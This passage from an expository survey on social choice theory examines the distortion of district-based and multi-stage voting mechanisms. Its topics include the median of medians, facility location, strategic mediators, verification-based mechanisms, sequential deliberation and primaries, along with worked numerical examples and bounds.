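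The lower bound on distortion for the highest average distance in any district is now 5, up from 4.24, and matches the known upper bound. Like the proof for lotteries, the proof uses two tied districts of two voters each. With four candidates, some candidate z must lose at least two such ties, say against x and y. In the first district, one voter stands at z and the other halfway between z and x. The second district has the same arrangement with y in place of x. The districts choose x and y as their representatives. The fourth candidate is placed so that the representatives' rankings don't reliably distinguish it from z, so the second stage can fail to elect z. The average distance to z is 1/2 in both districts, while every other candidate has an average distance of 5/2 in at least one of them.

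### Why these mechanisms reward lies

The mechanisms for general spaces are strategyproof only if they are dictatorships or there are at most two candidates. Voters in such spaces can rank the candidates in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

With three or more candidates, each district must therefore have a dictator. Suppose the dictator in every district stands halfway between x and y and votes for x, while the other λ − 1 voters stand at y. Every district sends x to the second stage, so x wins whatever rule that stage uses. The total distance to x is 2λ − 1 times the total distance to y, or 199 times with districts of 100 voters.

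The theorem also applies to the mechanism as a whole, so the distortion rises to 2n − 1, the same as for a dictatorship in a single vote.

Abam and colleagues list the design of strategyproof district mechanisms with low distortion as an open question. For deterministic mechanisms that must handle every ranking of three or more candidates, the theorem already gives a negative answer for total distance. The cost of a dictatorship depends on the measure, though:

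| Cost in general spaces, equal districts | Best with honest rankings | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of all voters | between 7 and 11 | 2n − 1 |
| Average distance of each district's farthest voter | between 4.24 and 7 | 2k + 1 |
| Highest average distance in any district | 5 | 2λ + 1 |
| Distance of the farthest voter | 3 | 3 |

The last column holds for at least two districts with at least two voters each. The dictator's favourite is at most twice as far from the best candidate as the dictator is, and electing it adds at most the distance between the two candidates to anyone's cost. The effect on the distortion depends on how much averaging shrinks the dictator's own distance in the cost measure. Averaging over districts can shrink it by a factor of k, and averaging within a district by a factor of λ. When the cost is the distance of the farthest voter, there is no averaging,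 so the dictator's distance from the best candidate is at most that candidate's cost, and the distortion stays at 3.

Voters may also want the winner to be as far away as possible, for example when the candidates are sites for a landfill. *Metric Distortion of Obnoxious Distributed Voting* (2024), also by Voudouris, compares the highest possible total distance with the winner's. The best distortion with rankings is 4·min(m, k) − 1 in general spaces, or 39 with ten candidates and ten districts. On a line it is again 7. The leftmost or rightmost candidate on a line always has the highest total distance, so the districts need only choose between those two. Majority votes in both stages achieve a distortion of 7, which follows from the same count of supporters as before, and they are strategyproof because there are only two candidates to choose from.

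## Districts on a line where any point can be chosen

With fixed candidates on a line, the best strategyproof district vote has a distortion of 7, because voters almost halfway between two candidates can decide the result. If any point on the line can win, each voter's favourite is her own position, so this problem is less severe. For total distance, the best distortion then falls to 3 for strategyproof mechanisms, and to 2 if voters are assumed to be honest.

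The line can represent many things besides a street, such as time. *The distortion of distributed facility location* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scheduling an online meeting between people in several cities. The cities are the districts, and a voter's position is her ideal time. Each city proposes a time, and one of the proposals is chosen.

In a single vote, electing the median voter's position minimizes the total distance and is strategyproof. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) observe in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* that even groups of voters can't gain by lying. Requiring strategyproofness therefore doesn't increase distortion in a single vote, but when voters are divided into districts, it raises the lowest achievable distortion from 2 to 3.

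### Order-statistic mechanisms

As before, an order-statistic mechanism takes the q-th voter from the left in each district and then the p-th representative from the left. Each district's representative is now that voter's own position instead of her favourite candidate. With three districts of five voters each, q = 3 and p = 2 give the median of the district medians.

These mechanisms are strategyproof for the same reason as with fixed candidates. By misreporting, a voter can only move her district's representative away from herself, and this never brings the winner closer to her.

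In their 2023 proof, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues state that if a voter moves her district's representative past the winner by misreporting her position, the position she reports wins. This isn't always true. Suppose the representatives are at 1, 2 and 3 and the median wins. If a voter at 1 moves her district's representative from 1 to 10, the winner is 3, not 10. The 2024 version corrects this step. It also lets q differ between districts and gives each representative a fixed weight, but neither of these two changes affects the argument.

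### The best possible distortion

For the four measures of cost used earlier with fixed candidates, the best distortion is known exactly, and an order-statistic mechanism is always among the best strategyproof ones:

| Cost, equal districts | Honest voters | Strategyproof | Voter who represents the district (q) | Winning representative (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance of all voters | 2 | 3 | median | median |
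| Distance of the farthest voter | 2 | 2 | any | any |
| Sum of the districts' farthest distances | 1 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | rightmost | 29% of the way from the left |
| Highest total distance in any district | 2 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 29% of the way from the left | rightmost |

With fixed candidates, the values in the strategyproof column would be 7, 3, 4.24 and 4.24. The results extend to unequal districts if the measures use each district's average distance instead of its total, and the mechanism for total distance weights each representative by the size of its district.

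### Total distance

Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris proved that the median of medians has a distortion of 3 and that no strategyproof mechanism does better. The upper bound follows from counting voters, much as it did with fixed candidates. Suppose the winner w is to the left of the best point o, at distance D, and let f be the share of voters who stand at w or further left. Each of these voters is D closer to w than to o, and everyone else is at most D closer to o. Therefore

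SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + (1 − 2f)nD,

and SC(o) is at least fnD, so the ratio is at most 1/f − 1. Here f is again at least 1/4, so the ratio is at most 3. With fixed candidates, the bound was 2/f − 1, or 7.

For example, suppose there are 101 districts of 101 voters. In 50 districts everyone stands at 0, and in the other 51 districts 50 voters stand at 0 and 51 at 1. The median of the district medians is 1, and the voters' total distance from it is 7,600. Their total distance from 0 is 2,601, so the ratio is 2.92.

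Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris showed that the best distortion for honest voters lies between 2 and 3. The 2023 paper gave a mechanism that achieves 2, which is therefore the best possible. Each district leaves out the leftmost and rightmost quarters of its voters and takes the average position of the rest as its representative. The median representative wins.

Suppose there are two districts of 100 voters, and the left representative wins a tie. One district has 50 voters at 0 and 50 at 1, and the other has all its voters at 1. The best point is 1, with a total distance of 50. If the split district sends its left median, 0 wins with a total of 150. If it sends the average position of the middle half of its voters, 0.5 wins with a total of 100, twice the minimum. The proof shows that no electorate is worse than this one. It moves voters towards the best point without lowering the ratio, until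 only two districts remain, one of them with all its voters at the best point.

Averaging all the voters in a district, instead of only the middle half, can elect a worse point. If the split district had 99 voters at 1 and one at 0, the average of all its voters would be 0.99. That point would win with a total distance of 2.98, compared with 1 for the best point. The middle half of the district is entirely at 1, so averaging only the middle half elects the best point.

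A compromise between 0 and 1 also prevents any mechanism from guaranteeing a ratio below 2. If ties go to the left, a district split evenly between 0 and 1 must send a point at 1/2 or further right, since otherwise a tie with a district at 1 would produce a ratio above 2. If 51 of 101 districts are evenly split and everyone in the other 50 stands at 0, an induction over the number of districts shows that the point sent by the 51 must win. With 100 voters per district, even a winning point of 1/2 has a total distance of 5,050, compared with 2,550 for 0.

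When a district sends the average position of its middle half, voters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a district has four voters at 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the other two districts send 3 and 8. The middle half consists of the voters at 2 and 6, so the district sends 4, which wins as the median of the three representatives. If the voter at 6 claims to be at 10, the middle half becomes 2 and 10, and the district sends 6. That also wins, so the winner is now at her true position. If the voter at 2 responds by claiming to be at 0, the average falls to 5. The guarantee of 2 holds only for the positions that voters report, and both of these voters have misreported theirs.

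### Protecting the worst-off voters and districts

If the cost is the distance to the farthest voter overall, every order-statistic mechanism has a distortion of 2. The best point is halfway between the leftmost and rightmost voters, and any voter's position is at most twice as far from the farthest voter as this midpoint is. The distortion can't be lowered even if voters are honest. If everyone in one district stands at −1 and everyone in another at 1, the representatives are −1 and 1, and both are twice as far from the farthest voter as 0 is. This argument depends on the requirement that the winner be a representative, but Procaccia and Tennenholtz had already shown that 2 is the best guarantee for deterministic strategyproof mechanisms in a single vote, while a strategyproof lottery can achieve 3/2.

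When the goal is to minimize the sum of the distances to each district's farthest voter, dividing voters into districts does no harm if they are honest. A district's farthest voter is always at one of its two ends. Her distance from a point z is the distance from z to the midpoint between the ends, plus half the distance between the ends. The second part doesn't depend on z, so the best point minimizes the total distance to the midpoints. Electing the median midpoint achieves this. But a voter at one end can shift her district's midpoint by lying about her position. In a district with voters at 0, 4 and 10, the voter at 10 can move the midpoint from 5 to 10 by claiming to be at 20.

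The best strategyproof mechanism has the same form as with fixed candidates. Each district sends its rightmost voter's position, and the representative a fraction t of the way from the left wins. D is the distance between the winner w and the best point o. The bounds are smaller here because a voter on the far side of w from o is at least D away from o, instead of at least D/2, and is D closer to w than to o.

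If o is to the left of w, the first reason lowers the bound to 1 + 1/(1 − t). If o is to the right of w, both reasons apply and the bound is 1/t − 1.

Electing the median representative would give bounds of 3 and 1 in the two cases. Setting t = 1 − 1/√2, about 29%, makes both bounds equal to 1 + √2, so with ten districts the third representative from the left wins.

Now let the cost be the highest total distance in any district. If voters are honest, each district can send its voters' average position as its representative, and it doesn't matter which representative wins. The distance from a district's average position to o is at most its voters' average distance from o. Electing any of these representatives instead of o therefore raises each district's average distance by at most the highest district average for o, so the distortion is at most 2.

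As with fixed candidates, the best strategyproof mechanism for this measure swaps the rules of the two stages. Each district picks as its representative the position of the voter 29% of the way from the left, and the rightmost representative wins. If o is to the left of w, about 71% of the voters in the winner's district are at w or to its right, which limits how good o can be for that district. If o is to the right of w, every district has at least 29% of its voters at w or to its left, because no representative is to the right of w. The calculation is the same as before, with shares of voters in place of shares of districts.

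### Why 1 + √2 is the limit

For the highest total distance in any district, the lower-bound proof by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues is short enough to give in full. It shows how one voter's possible lie fixes what her district must send. Take a strategyproof mechanism and two districts of 99 voters:

- District A has 70 voters at 0 and 29 at 1.
- District B has 29 voters at 1 and 70 at 2.

1. Suppose district A sends some point y other than 0. Move one of the voters at 1 to y. The district must still send y. Otherwise, in an election with this district alone, the voter who now stands at y could claim to be at 1. The reports would then be those of the original district A, and y would win, at distance 0 from her.
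2. Move the other 28 voters from 1 to y in the same way. The district now has 70 voters at 0 and 29 at y, and it still sends y. (If y is 1, nobody has to move.)
3. In an election with this district alone, y wins. The voters' total distance to y is 70 times the distance between 0 and y, while their total distance to 0 is only 29 times that distance. The ratio is 70/29, or about 2.4138. A mechanism with a lower distortion must therefore send 0 from district A. By symmetry, it must send 2 from district B.
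4. Put the two districts together. The representatives are 0 and 2, so one of them wins, say 0. The total distance to 0 is 29 in district A and 29 + 140 = 169 in district B. The total distance to 1 is 70 in each district. The ratio is 169/70, or about 2.4143.

Every strategyproof mechanism therefore has a distortion of at least 2.4138. Larger districts, in which the ratio of the two groups is closer to 1 + √2, bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1 + √2.

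If voters were honest, district A could send its average, about 0.29, and district B could send about 1.71. Either point has a highest total distance of 140, exactly twice the 70 for the point 1. The extra loss arises because, under a strategyproof mechanism, 29 voters at 1 can't move their district's representative away from the 70 voters at 0.

The proof uses locality when it moves a district from one election to another. It also requires the winner to be a representative, since otherwise the second stage could elect the point 1. Moving voters to their own representative's position is also the main step in the proof that no strategyproof mechanism has a distortion below 3 for total distance.

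Later papers study the placement of more than one facility. In *Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location* (2026), the facilities must stand at voters' positions, and a voter's cost is either her total distance to all of them or her distance to the farthest. The upper and lower bounds for deterministic strategyproof mechanisms match for two facilities and differ slightly for three or more, and the paper leaves randomized mechanisms as an open question. *Constrained Distributed Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location Problems with Max-Variant Cost* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds for two facilities under four measures when only certain locations are available. If voters instead want a facility to be far away and any point can be chosen, *Distributed Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2024) shows that no mechanism that resists lies by groups as well as individuals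 has bounded distortion under the three measures it considers.

### One person with several locations

The median of medians is older than the work on districts. Procaccia and Tennenholtz studied people who each control several locations, such as an estate agent who wants a new facility to be near all the properties they handle. Each person reports their locations, and their cost is the total distance from these locations to the facility. The mechanism that takes each person's median location, and then the median of these weighted by each person's number of locations, is strategyproof and has a distortion of 3. Both the mechanism and the proof that 3 is optimal come from work by Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia on learning from data that people may misreport.

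If we treat owners as districts and locations as voters, the upper bound of 3 also applies to district votes. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris point out that the lower bound does not. It depends on the owners' incentives, but in a district vote the individual voters are the ones who may lie.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also proposed a lottery that draws an owner with probability proportional to their number of locations and elects that owner's median. They could determine its distortion only for two owners. In *Tighter Bounds for Facility Games*, Lu, Wang and Zhou (2009) proved that for any number of owners the distortion is 3 minus twice the smallest owner's share of all locations. If all owners have the same number of locations, this is 2 for two owners but 2.96 for 50, hardly better than without a lottery. They also showed that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee less than 1.33, which left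 a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

### Representatives who may lie

A district's representative may also try to influence the result on the district's behalf. Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators*, study a model where both the voters and their representatives, called mediators, can lie. Each voter reports her position to her district's mediator, who then reports the positions of all his voters to the center, which picks the winner. The mediator's only aim is to minimize his voters' total distance from the winner, and he may misreport their positions to do so.

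The center in this model receives a position for every voter, so if the mediators were honest, it could elect the overall median without any loss. The loss therefore comes entirely from the mediators' incentives. In an ordinary district vote, some of the loss also occurs because each district sends only one point.

No mechanism with finite distortion makes honesty a dominant strategy for everyone. Suppose there is one voter, who may be at x or y, and one mediator. To keep distortion finite, the center must elect whatever point the mediator reports. If the voter's strategy is to report y when she is at x, the mediator does best to change the report back to x, so honesty isn't always his best strategy. This happens even though the two want the same outcome, and Babaioff and colleagues show that charging them money wouldn't help.

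They therefore use a weaker standard, under which honesty must be best for each voter if her own mediator is honest, and best for each mediator if his own voters are honest, whatever all the others do. The weighted median of medians meets this standard. By lying, a mediator can only move the winner further from his voters' median, which never reduces their total distance to the winner. The distortion is again 3, the lowest any deterministic mechanism can achieve.

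A lottery can lower the distortion to 2. The center lists every district's median once for each voter in the district, sorts the list from left to right, and draws the winner uniformly from the middle half.

To compare this with the older mechanisms, consider the gap between two neighbouring voters, with a share s of all voters to its left, where s is at most 1/2. The total distance from the voters to the winner is the sum of all such gaps, each multiplied by the number of voters who must cross it. If the overall median wins, a share s of the voters cross this gap, which is the minimum. If the winner is to the left of the gap, a share 1 − s cross it. If the winner is there with probability P, the expected number of crossings is 1 + P(1/s − 2) times the minimum. A district's median can be to the left of the gap only if at least half its voters are, so at most a share 2s of the district medians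 are to the left.

- Under the median of medians, P can be 1 once 2s reaches 1/2. With s = 1/4, the ratio is 3.
- If the center draws from the whole list, which is the lottery of Procaccia and Tennenholtz, P can be 2s. The ratio is 3 − 4s, which is close to 3 when s is small.
- If it draws from the middle half, P is at most 4s − 1/2, and 0 if s is below 1/8. The ratio is at most 6 − 8s − 1/(2s), which peaks at 2 when s = 1/4.

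The middle-half lottery therefore excludes small groups at the edges, which make drawing from the whole list perform poorly. It also avoids the all-or-nothing choice that makes the median of medians perform poorly.

No lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2. Suppose district A has 51 voters at 0 and 50 at 1, and all 101 voters of district B are at 1. The winner lies between 0 and 1. A's mediator wants the expected winning position to be as far left as possible, just as he would if all his voters were at 0. His reports in these two cases must lead to the same expected position, or he would always send the more favourable one. The expected position is therefore the same as when all of A's voters are at 0 and all of B's are at 1. By the same reasoning about B's mediator, it is also the same in the mirror-image election, where A's voters are all at 0 and B has 50 at 0 and 51 at 1. The expected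 total distances in the original and mirror-image elections add up to at least 202, so one of them is at least 101. The smallest possible total in each is 51, so the ratio is at least 1.98, and larger districts bring it closer to 2.

A deterministic mechanism can't avoid a ratio of almost 3 by electing a compromise p between 0 and 1 in both elections. Suppose A's voters are all at 0, and B has 50 voters at 0 and 51 at p. B's mediator can get p, his voters' median, by reporting that the 51 are at 1. To remove his reason to lie, the mechanism must also elect p when he reports honestly. The voters' total distance to p is then 151p, compared with 51p to 0, so the ratio is again almost 3.

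If the mediators and voters were honest, the center could replace the draw with the average of the middle half of the list. This never increases the total distance, so it gives a deterministic rule with a distortion of 2. But it rewards exaggeration, as does averaging the middle half of each district's voters.

If only voters may lie, random dictatorship in both stages has a distortion slightly below 2. The drawn voter's own position wins, and by the triangle inequality through the best point, its expected total distance is at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum. If mediators may lie too, each would replace all his voters' positions with their median. The lottery would then be a draw among the medians, with a distortion of up to 3 − 2/k for k equal districts.

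Babaioff and colleagues conclude that, with a second layer of mediators, no mechanism with finite distortion can meet even the much weaker requirement that honesty be best for each participant when all the others are honest. Suppose mediator A represents voters at 0, 0 and 1, mediator B represents two voters at 2, and both report to mediator C, who reports to the center. If C places all five voters at the same point, the center must elect that point to keep distortion finite, so C can obtain any winner he likes. To leave him no reason to lie, the center must always elect the median of the positions he reports, which is 1 here. But then A gains by reporting his voter at 1 as being at 0, because the median moves to 0 and the total distance from A's voters to the winner falls from 2 to 1.

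Repeated medians work only if each mediator takes the positions he receives at face value. Under this assumption, s stages of medians, including the center's, have a distortion of 2^s − 1. This matches the earlier bound for levels that each choose optimally from what they receive. The distortion of every other mechanism also grows exponentially with s, because it is at least 2^(s−2) − 1 even under the same assumption.

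## Stages that check reports or let voters bargain

A strategyproof mechanism that can't verify reports has to ignore much of what voters say. A later stage can help by checking some of the reports. It can also let voters bargain or vote again, but the guarantees then usually depend on a weaker standard than strategyproofness.

### Checking a few voters

Suppose a facility can go anywhere on a line and the goal is to minimize its distance from the farthest voter. The best point is halfway between the leftmost and rightmost voters, but either of them can pull it closer by exaggerating. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, remove this incentive by checking those two voters' positions before placing the facility. If either has lied, the mechanism drops the false report and starts again with the remaining voters. A voter in the middle can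 affect the result only by claiming to be at one end, and that claim would trigger a check. Two checks therefore lower the distortion to 1, from 2 for the best deterministic strategyproof mechanism and 3/2 for the best randomized one. The revelation principle doesn't rule this out, because a liar no longer gets the same result as an honest voter with the same ballot.

The method also works in districts, where the rule elects the median of the districts' midpoints. This median minimizes the sum of the distances to each district's farthest voter. Checking both end voters in every district would make the rule strategyproof, because an end voter who lies and is dropped only moves her district's midpoint away from herself. With ten districts, 20 checks would lower the distortion from 2.41 to 1.

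For general elections, Fotakis and colleagues let voters place any non-negative values on the m candidates, without normalization. No strategyproof lottery can then guarantee more than 1/m of the best welfare unless it checks reports, and electing a candidate at random already guarantees 1/m. Suppose m voters each value a different candidate and nobody else. Each voter only wants to raise her candidate's chance of winning, so in a strategyproof lottery that chance can't depend on how large a value she reports. Some candidate has a chance of at most 1/m. If that candidate's supporter has a value of a million and the other voters have values of 1, the lottery achieves at most slightly more than 1/m of the best welfare.

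The main mechanism that Fotakis and colleagues propose, the Power mechanism, has a parameter ℓ and works as follows:

1. Add up the reported values for each candidate, and pick a tentative winner c with probability proportional to the ℓ-th power of the total.
2. Draw a voter ℓ times, each time with probability proportional to the value that the voter reported for c.
3. Check the drawn voters. If all of them were honest, c wins. Otherwise, drop the false reports and return to step 1.

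Raising the totals to the power ℓ favours the best candidate. If three candidates have totals of 50, 30 and 20, the first wins with probability 66% when ℓ is 2 and 99.4% when ℓ is 10. With m candidates, the expected welfare is at least m^(−1/(ℓ+1)) times the maximum. Setting ℓ to ln(m)/ε guarantees at least 1 − ε of the maximum. For 100 candidates, about 46 checks guarantee 90% of the maximum, regardless of the number of voters.

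A voter who lies has the same effect on the result as one who doesn't vote. If she claims to value c at a million, c becomes a likely tentative winner, but the mechanism will then almost certainly draw her in step 2 and drop her report. Whenever it doesn't draw her, the candidates' relative chances are the same as if she hadn't voted. The remaining question is whether voting honestly is better than not voting.

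Under the Power mechanism, an honest ballot is sometimes not a voter's best option, though she can gain only a little by lying. Suppose one voter values a at 1 and b at 0.5, and all the others value only a. Without her ballot, a is certain to win, but her honest ballot gives b a slight chance. The mechanism is therefore only approximately strategyproof, in the sense that an honest voter gets at least a 1 − ε fraction of the utility she could get by lying.

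Two variants are fully strategyproof. Partial Power needs on the order of ln(m)/ε² checks and sometimes elects nobody, which gives everyone a value of 0. The Exponential mechanism elects each candidate with a probability that grows exponentially with their total. Under unit-sum values, it comes within εn of the best welfare with ln(m)/ε checks on average. This guarantee can be meaningless, because the best candidate's welfare may be only about n/m. To guarantee a share 1 − ε of the best welfare, the mechanism needs m·ln(m)/ε checks, or about 4,600 with 100 candidates and ε = 0.1. Fotakis and colleagues prove that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. If a strategyproof mechanism uses only the candidates' totals, is unaffected by multiplying all values by the same number, always elects someone, and checks only a vanishing share of the voters, it must ignore the ballots.

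Any strategyproof mechanism that guarantees a fixed share of the best welfare must make a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of m. The proof uses m large groups of voters. Each group cares about only one candidate, whom each member values at either 1 or almost nothing. Let p_k be the candidate's chance of winning when k members of the group report a 1. A voter who hardly cares could falsely report a 1 and raise that chance from p_{k−1} to p_k, so the mechanism must check each of the k voters with probability at least p_k − p_{k−1}. The expected number of checks in the group is therefore at least k(p_k − p_{k−1}). Now let the number of genuine 1s in each group be k with probability 1/2^(k+1). Averaging over k and summing over the groups shows that the expected number of checks is at least half the expected welfare, minus 1/2. The best of m such groups has about log₂ m genuine 1s,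 so a mechanism that achieves a fixed share of this welfare needs on the order of log m checks.

An obvious objection is that an official can check a home address but not how much somebody likes a candidate. Fotakis and colleagues concede that such checks are more natural in some applications than in others, and their examples of easy checks involve addresses. The checks must also be exact, because earlier research they cite found that ruling out only lies above a certain size doesn't help in designing strategyproof mechanisms. An honest voter who is unsure whether a candidate is worth 0.6 or 0.7 to her has no exact value to check. In a political election, officials would also have to connect ballots with names to make the checks. The limits on the number of checks apply only if voters are honest, as they should be if lying is pointless. If many lie anyway, the Power mechanism has to restart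 repeatedly and check more voters.

### Bargaining in pairs

Voting requires a list of candidates, and the best option may not be on it. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* gives the example of a university that asks for ideas to improve its campus. People propose a new gym, library or student center, but two of them talking it over might prefer a combination of new gym equipment, a better dining hall and some money for scholarships. The proposed procedure starts with some voter's favourite option as the fallback. In each round, two randomly drawn voters look for an option they both accept. If they fail, the fallback stands. The outcome of each round becomes the next pair's fallback, and the outcome of the last round is the final decision.

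The analysis assumes that each pair reaches the Nash bargaining solution, the option that maximizes the product of the two voters' gains over the fallback. Suppose the options are points on a line, the fallback is at 10, and the two voters are at 2 and 6:

| Agreement | Gain of the voter at 2 | Gain of the voter at 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
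| 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The two voters agree on 6. The voter at 6 gets what she wants because the fallback would hurt her less. If the next pair stands at 1 and 5, the decision moves from 6 to 5. If the pair after that stands at 3 and 9, the decision stays at 5, since any move would hurt one of them.

In each case, the result is the median of the two voters' positions and the fallback. This also holds on any median graph, a network where, for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair. Lines, trees and grids are median graphs. So are sets of packages of yes-or-no decisions, if the distance between two packages is the number of decisions on which they differ.

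On median graphs, the distortion approaches at most 1.208 as the number of rounds grows. On a line, this follows from looking at any gap between neighbouring voters, with a share f of the voters on the smaller side. The decision crosses to that side only if both drawn voters are there, which has probability f², and it crosses back with probability (1 − f)². In the long run, it is on the smaller side with probability f²/(f² + (1 − f)²), the same formula as in the "proportional to squares" lottery for two candidates. The expected number of voters who must cross the gap to reach the decision is then (1 − f)/(f² + (1 − f)²) times the minimum, which peaks at about 1.207 times when f is 29%.

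Nine rounds are enough for a distortion below 1.22, however many voters there are. They involve at most 19 different voters, including the one who supplies the first fallback. Stopping after one round is worse, because a mechanism that can only pick a voter's favourite or the median of three voters' favourites has a distortion of at least 1.316 on some median graphs.

If the organizers know the graph, however, they can often do better with a vote. On a line, electing the median voter's position has a distortion of 1 and is strategyproof. With yes-or-no issues and every package available, a majority vote on each issue does equally well. The case for bargaining is therefore strongest when nobody can write down the options in advance.

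### Honest bargaining as an equilibrium

In the version where the two voters report their favourite points and a platform computes the median, reporting honestly in every round is a subgame-perfect equilibrium on a median graph. This means that at any stage, whatever has happened before, a voter can't gain by lying if everyone else is honest from then on.

Strategyproofness would require honesty to be best whatever the others do. In the last round, honesty is best even if the other voter lies. In earlier rounds, it is best only as long as later reports don't depend on the agreement just reached. For example, suppose one more round follows the round with voters at 2 and 6 and a fallback of 10, and the next two voters plan to both report 0 if the fallback is 6 and both report 6 otherwise. The voter at 6 then does better to report 7, which makes 7 the fallback and 6 the final decision, because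 honesty would lead to 0. The equilibrium excludes this plan because the next pair would have no good reason to follow it, but strategyproofness would require honesty to be best even against such a plan.

The equilibrium also reveals little about how people bargain face to face, since they may bluff or refuse to settle. It can fail in other spaces too, even in a single round. Suppose two voters stand at (0, 0) and (4, 0) in a plane with straight-line distances, and the fallback is (2, 3). Honest reports lead to (2, 0), at distance 2 from the first voter. If she claims to stand at (0, 1), she seems closer to the fallback and so has less to fear from it. The Nash solution for these reports is about (1.62, 0.59), which is 1.73 from her true position.

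In general spaces, the distortion of sequential deliberation can be as high as 3, so its worst case is no better than random dictatorship's 3 − 2/n. A bad example is a star with one voter at the end of each arm, where each pair of voters also has its own compromise that both like very slightly better than the centre. Each pair chooses that compromise, which is almost three times as far from every other voter as the centre is. Bargaining still makes very bad outcomes rarer in such spaces. Its squared distortion is at most 41, and at most 3 on median graphs, whereas random dictatorship's has no upper limit.

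### Primaries

In a primary system, each party's voters choose a nominee from the party's candidates, and then all voters choose between the nominees. All voters provide new information in the general election, unlike in the second stage of a district vote. Borodin, Lev and colleagues compared this system with a direct election for spatial preferences in *Primarily About Primaries* (2019), and added simulations and more complicated procedures in an extended version (2024). They assume that voters honestly rank the candidates by distance at both stages, and leave manipulation to future work.

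A primary can keep a divisive candidate from winning. In one example, 24 voters are at 0 on a line, 26 just below 0.5, 23 just above 0.5 and 27 at 1, with candidates at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A direct plurality vote elects the candidate at 0.9, whose total distance from the voters is 46% above the lowest total of any candidate. If the voters and candidates on each side of 0.5 form a party and hold a plurality primary, the parties nominate the candidates at 0.4 and 0.9. The candidate at 0.4 then wins by 73 votes to 27, with a total distance only 2% above the lowest.

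Primaries can produce very poor winners when one party is very small. Suppose the left party has one voter at 0 and candidates at 0 and just below 1, and the right party has 999 voters at 1 and a single candidate just beyond 2. The left party's only voter nominates the candidate at 0. The other 999 voters are slightly closer to that candidate than to the one beyond 2, so the candidate at 0 wins. The winner's total distance from the voters is almost 1,000 times that of the candidate just below 1, who has the minimum.

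If each of two parties has at least a share α of the voters, and the primary rule has a distortion of φ when used in a single vote, the whole procedure has a distortion of at most 3(1 − α + φ)/α. The factor of 3 comes from the majority vote between the nominees, and (1 − α + φ)/α limits how bad a nominee can be for the electorate as a whole, including voters who had no say in the nomination. With two equal parties (α = 1/2) and φ = 3, the bound is 21.

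The true worst case may be lower, but it is at least 7 for any deterministic rule that uses rankings. Suppose candidates o and x are 2 apart and each party has 50 voters. In one party, 25 voters stand at o and the other 25 stand halfway between o and x, so they can rank x first. The primary is tied, and we can call its winner x. The other party's voters all stand at o, but their only candidate stands at the same point as x. Both nominees then have a total distance of 175 from the voters, compared with 25 for o. As in districts, a quarter of the voters are enough to decide the outcome.

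In this example, the second party's voters are in the middle of the first party's territory. Borodin and colleagues show that when parties can overlap like this, primaries can't improve a rule's worst case, apart from a technicality about one extra candidate. Primaries can help a great deal if a dividing line separates the parties. The researchers constructed a rule whose distortion on a line is unbounded in direct elections but bounded with primaries, as long as neither party is too small. But they designed that rule for this purpose, and plurality and the Borda count gain nothing in the worst case even when the parties are separate.

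The simulations covered 208 combinations of settings, with voters spread evenly over a space of up to ten dimensions. For plurality, primaries gave significantly lower average distortion than direct elections in 183 combinations when the parties were separate, and in all but five when party membership was random. For Copeland's rule, direct elections were better in all but one, probably because a party can eliminate the candidate who would beat all the others head to head. Each further round of elimination multiplies the worst-case bound by another factor, while adding parties matters only because it makes each party smaller.

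Honesty is a strong assumption here, because primary voters often have reason to consider who can win. Suppose the left party has candidates at 0 and 4 and voters at 1, 1 and 4, while the right party has one candidate at 7 and voters at 5, 7 and 7. If everyone votes honestly, the left party nominates the candidate at 0, who loses to the candidate at 7 by four votes to two. If one of the voters at 1 instead supports the candidate at 4, that candidate wins the primary and then the election, also by four votes to two. The voter's distance from the winner falls from 6 to 3. She gains by lying even though each stage is strategyproof on its own, since each is a majority vote between two candidates or has only one candidate. In this case the lie also helps the electorate, reducing the total distance from 17 to 13.

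Strategic behaviour is harder to predict when parties hold primaries one after another and voters see each result before the next primary. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) models this case. A voter's full plan has to cover every possible set of nominees, and the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of parties.

### Welfare when voters are strategic

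If some lies do no harm, a natural question is how bad the result is once everyone has voted tactically. A Nash equilibrium does not by itself guarantee a good result. For example, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote for a candidate whom everyone hates, because no single voter can change the result.

Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, therefore consider only equilibria that voters can reach from honest ballots. Voters see the current result and change their ballots one at a time, always to the ballot that gives them the best winner available at that moment. The measure of a candidate's quality is the score they would have had if everyone had voted honestly:

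| Rule | Quality lost at the worst such equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Plurality | at most one vote |
| Veto, three candidates | at most one point |
| Veto, four or more candidates | a factor of at least order m |
| Borda count, four or more candidates | a factor of at least order n |

Plurality does well because voters who start from honest ballots only switch away from losing candidates, and only to a candidate who wins as a result. The leader's total never falls, so a candidate who starts two votes behind can never catch up.

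Under veto, each voter names one candidate to vote against. Brânzei and colleagues construct an example with ten candidates and 377 voters in which eight of the candidates are each ranked last by only two voters. Yet a long series of vote changes, each sensible for the voter who makes it, leads to an equilibrium that elects a candidate whom 337 voters rank last.

An honest score isn't the same as welfare, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result for plurality also limits distortion. The equilibrium winner has at least n/m − 1 first places, which raises the bound under unit-sum values only from m² to m²n/(n − m). For spatial preferences, a share of at least 1/m − 1/n of the voters prefer the winner to the best candidate, and the earlier bound of 2/f − 1 applies. With 1,000 voters and five candidates:

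| | Unit-sum values | Spatial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, honest ballots | at most 25 | at most 9 |
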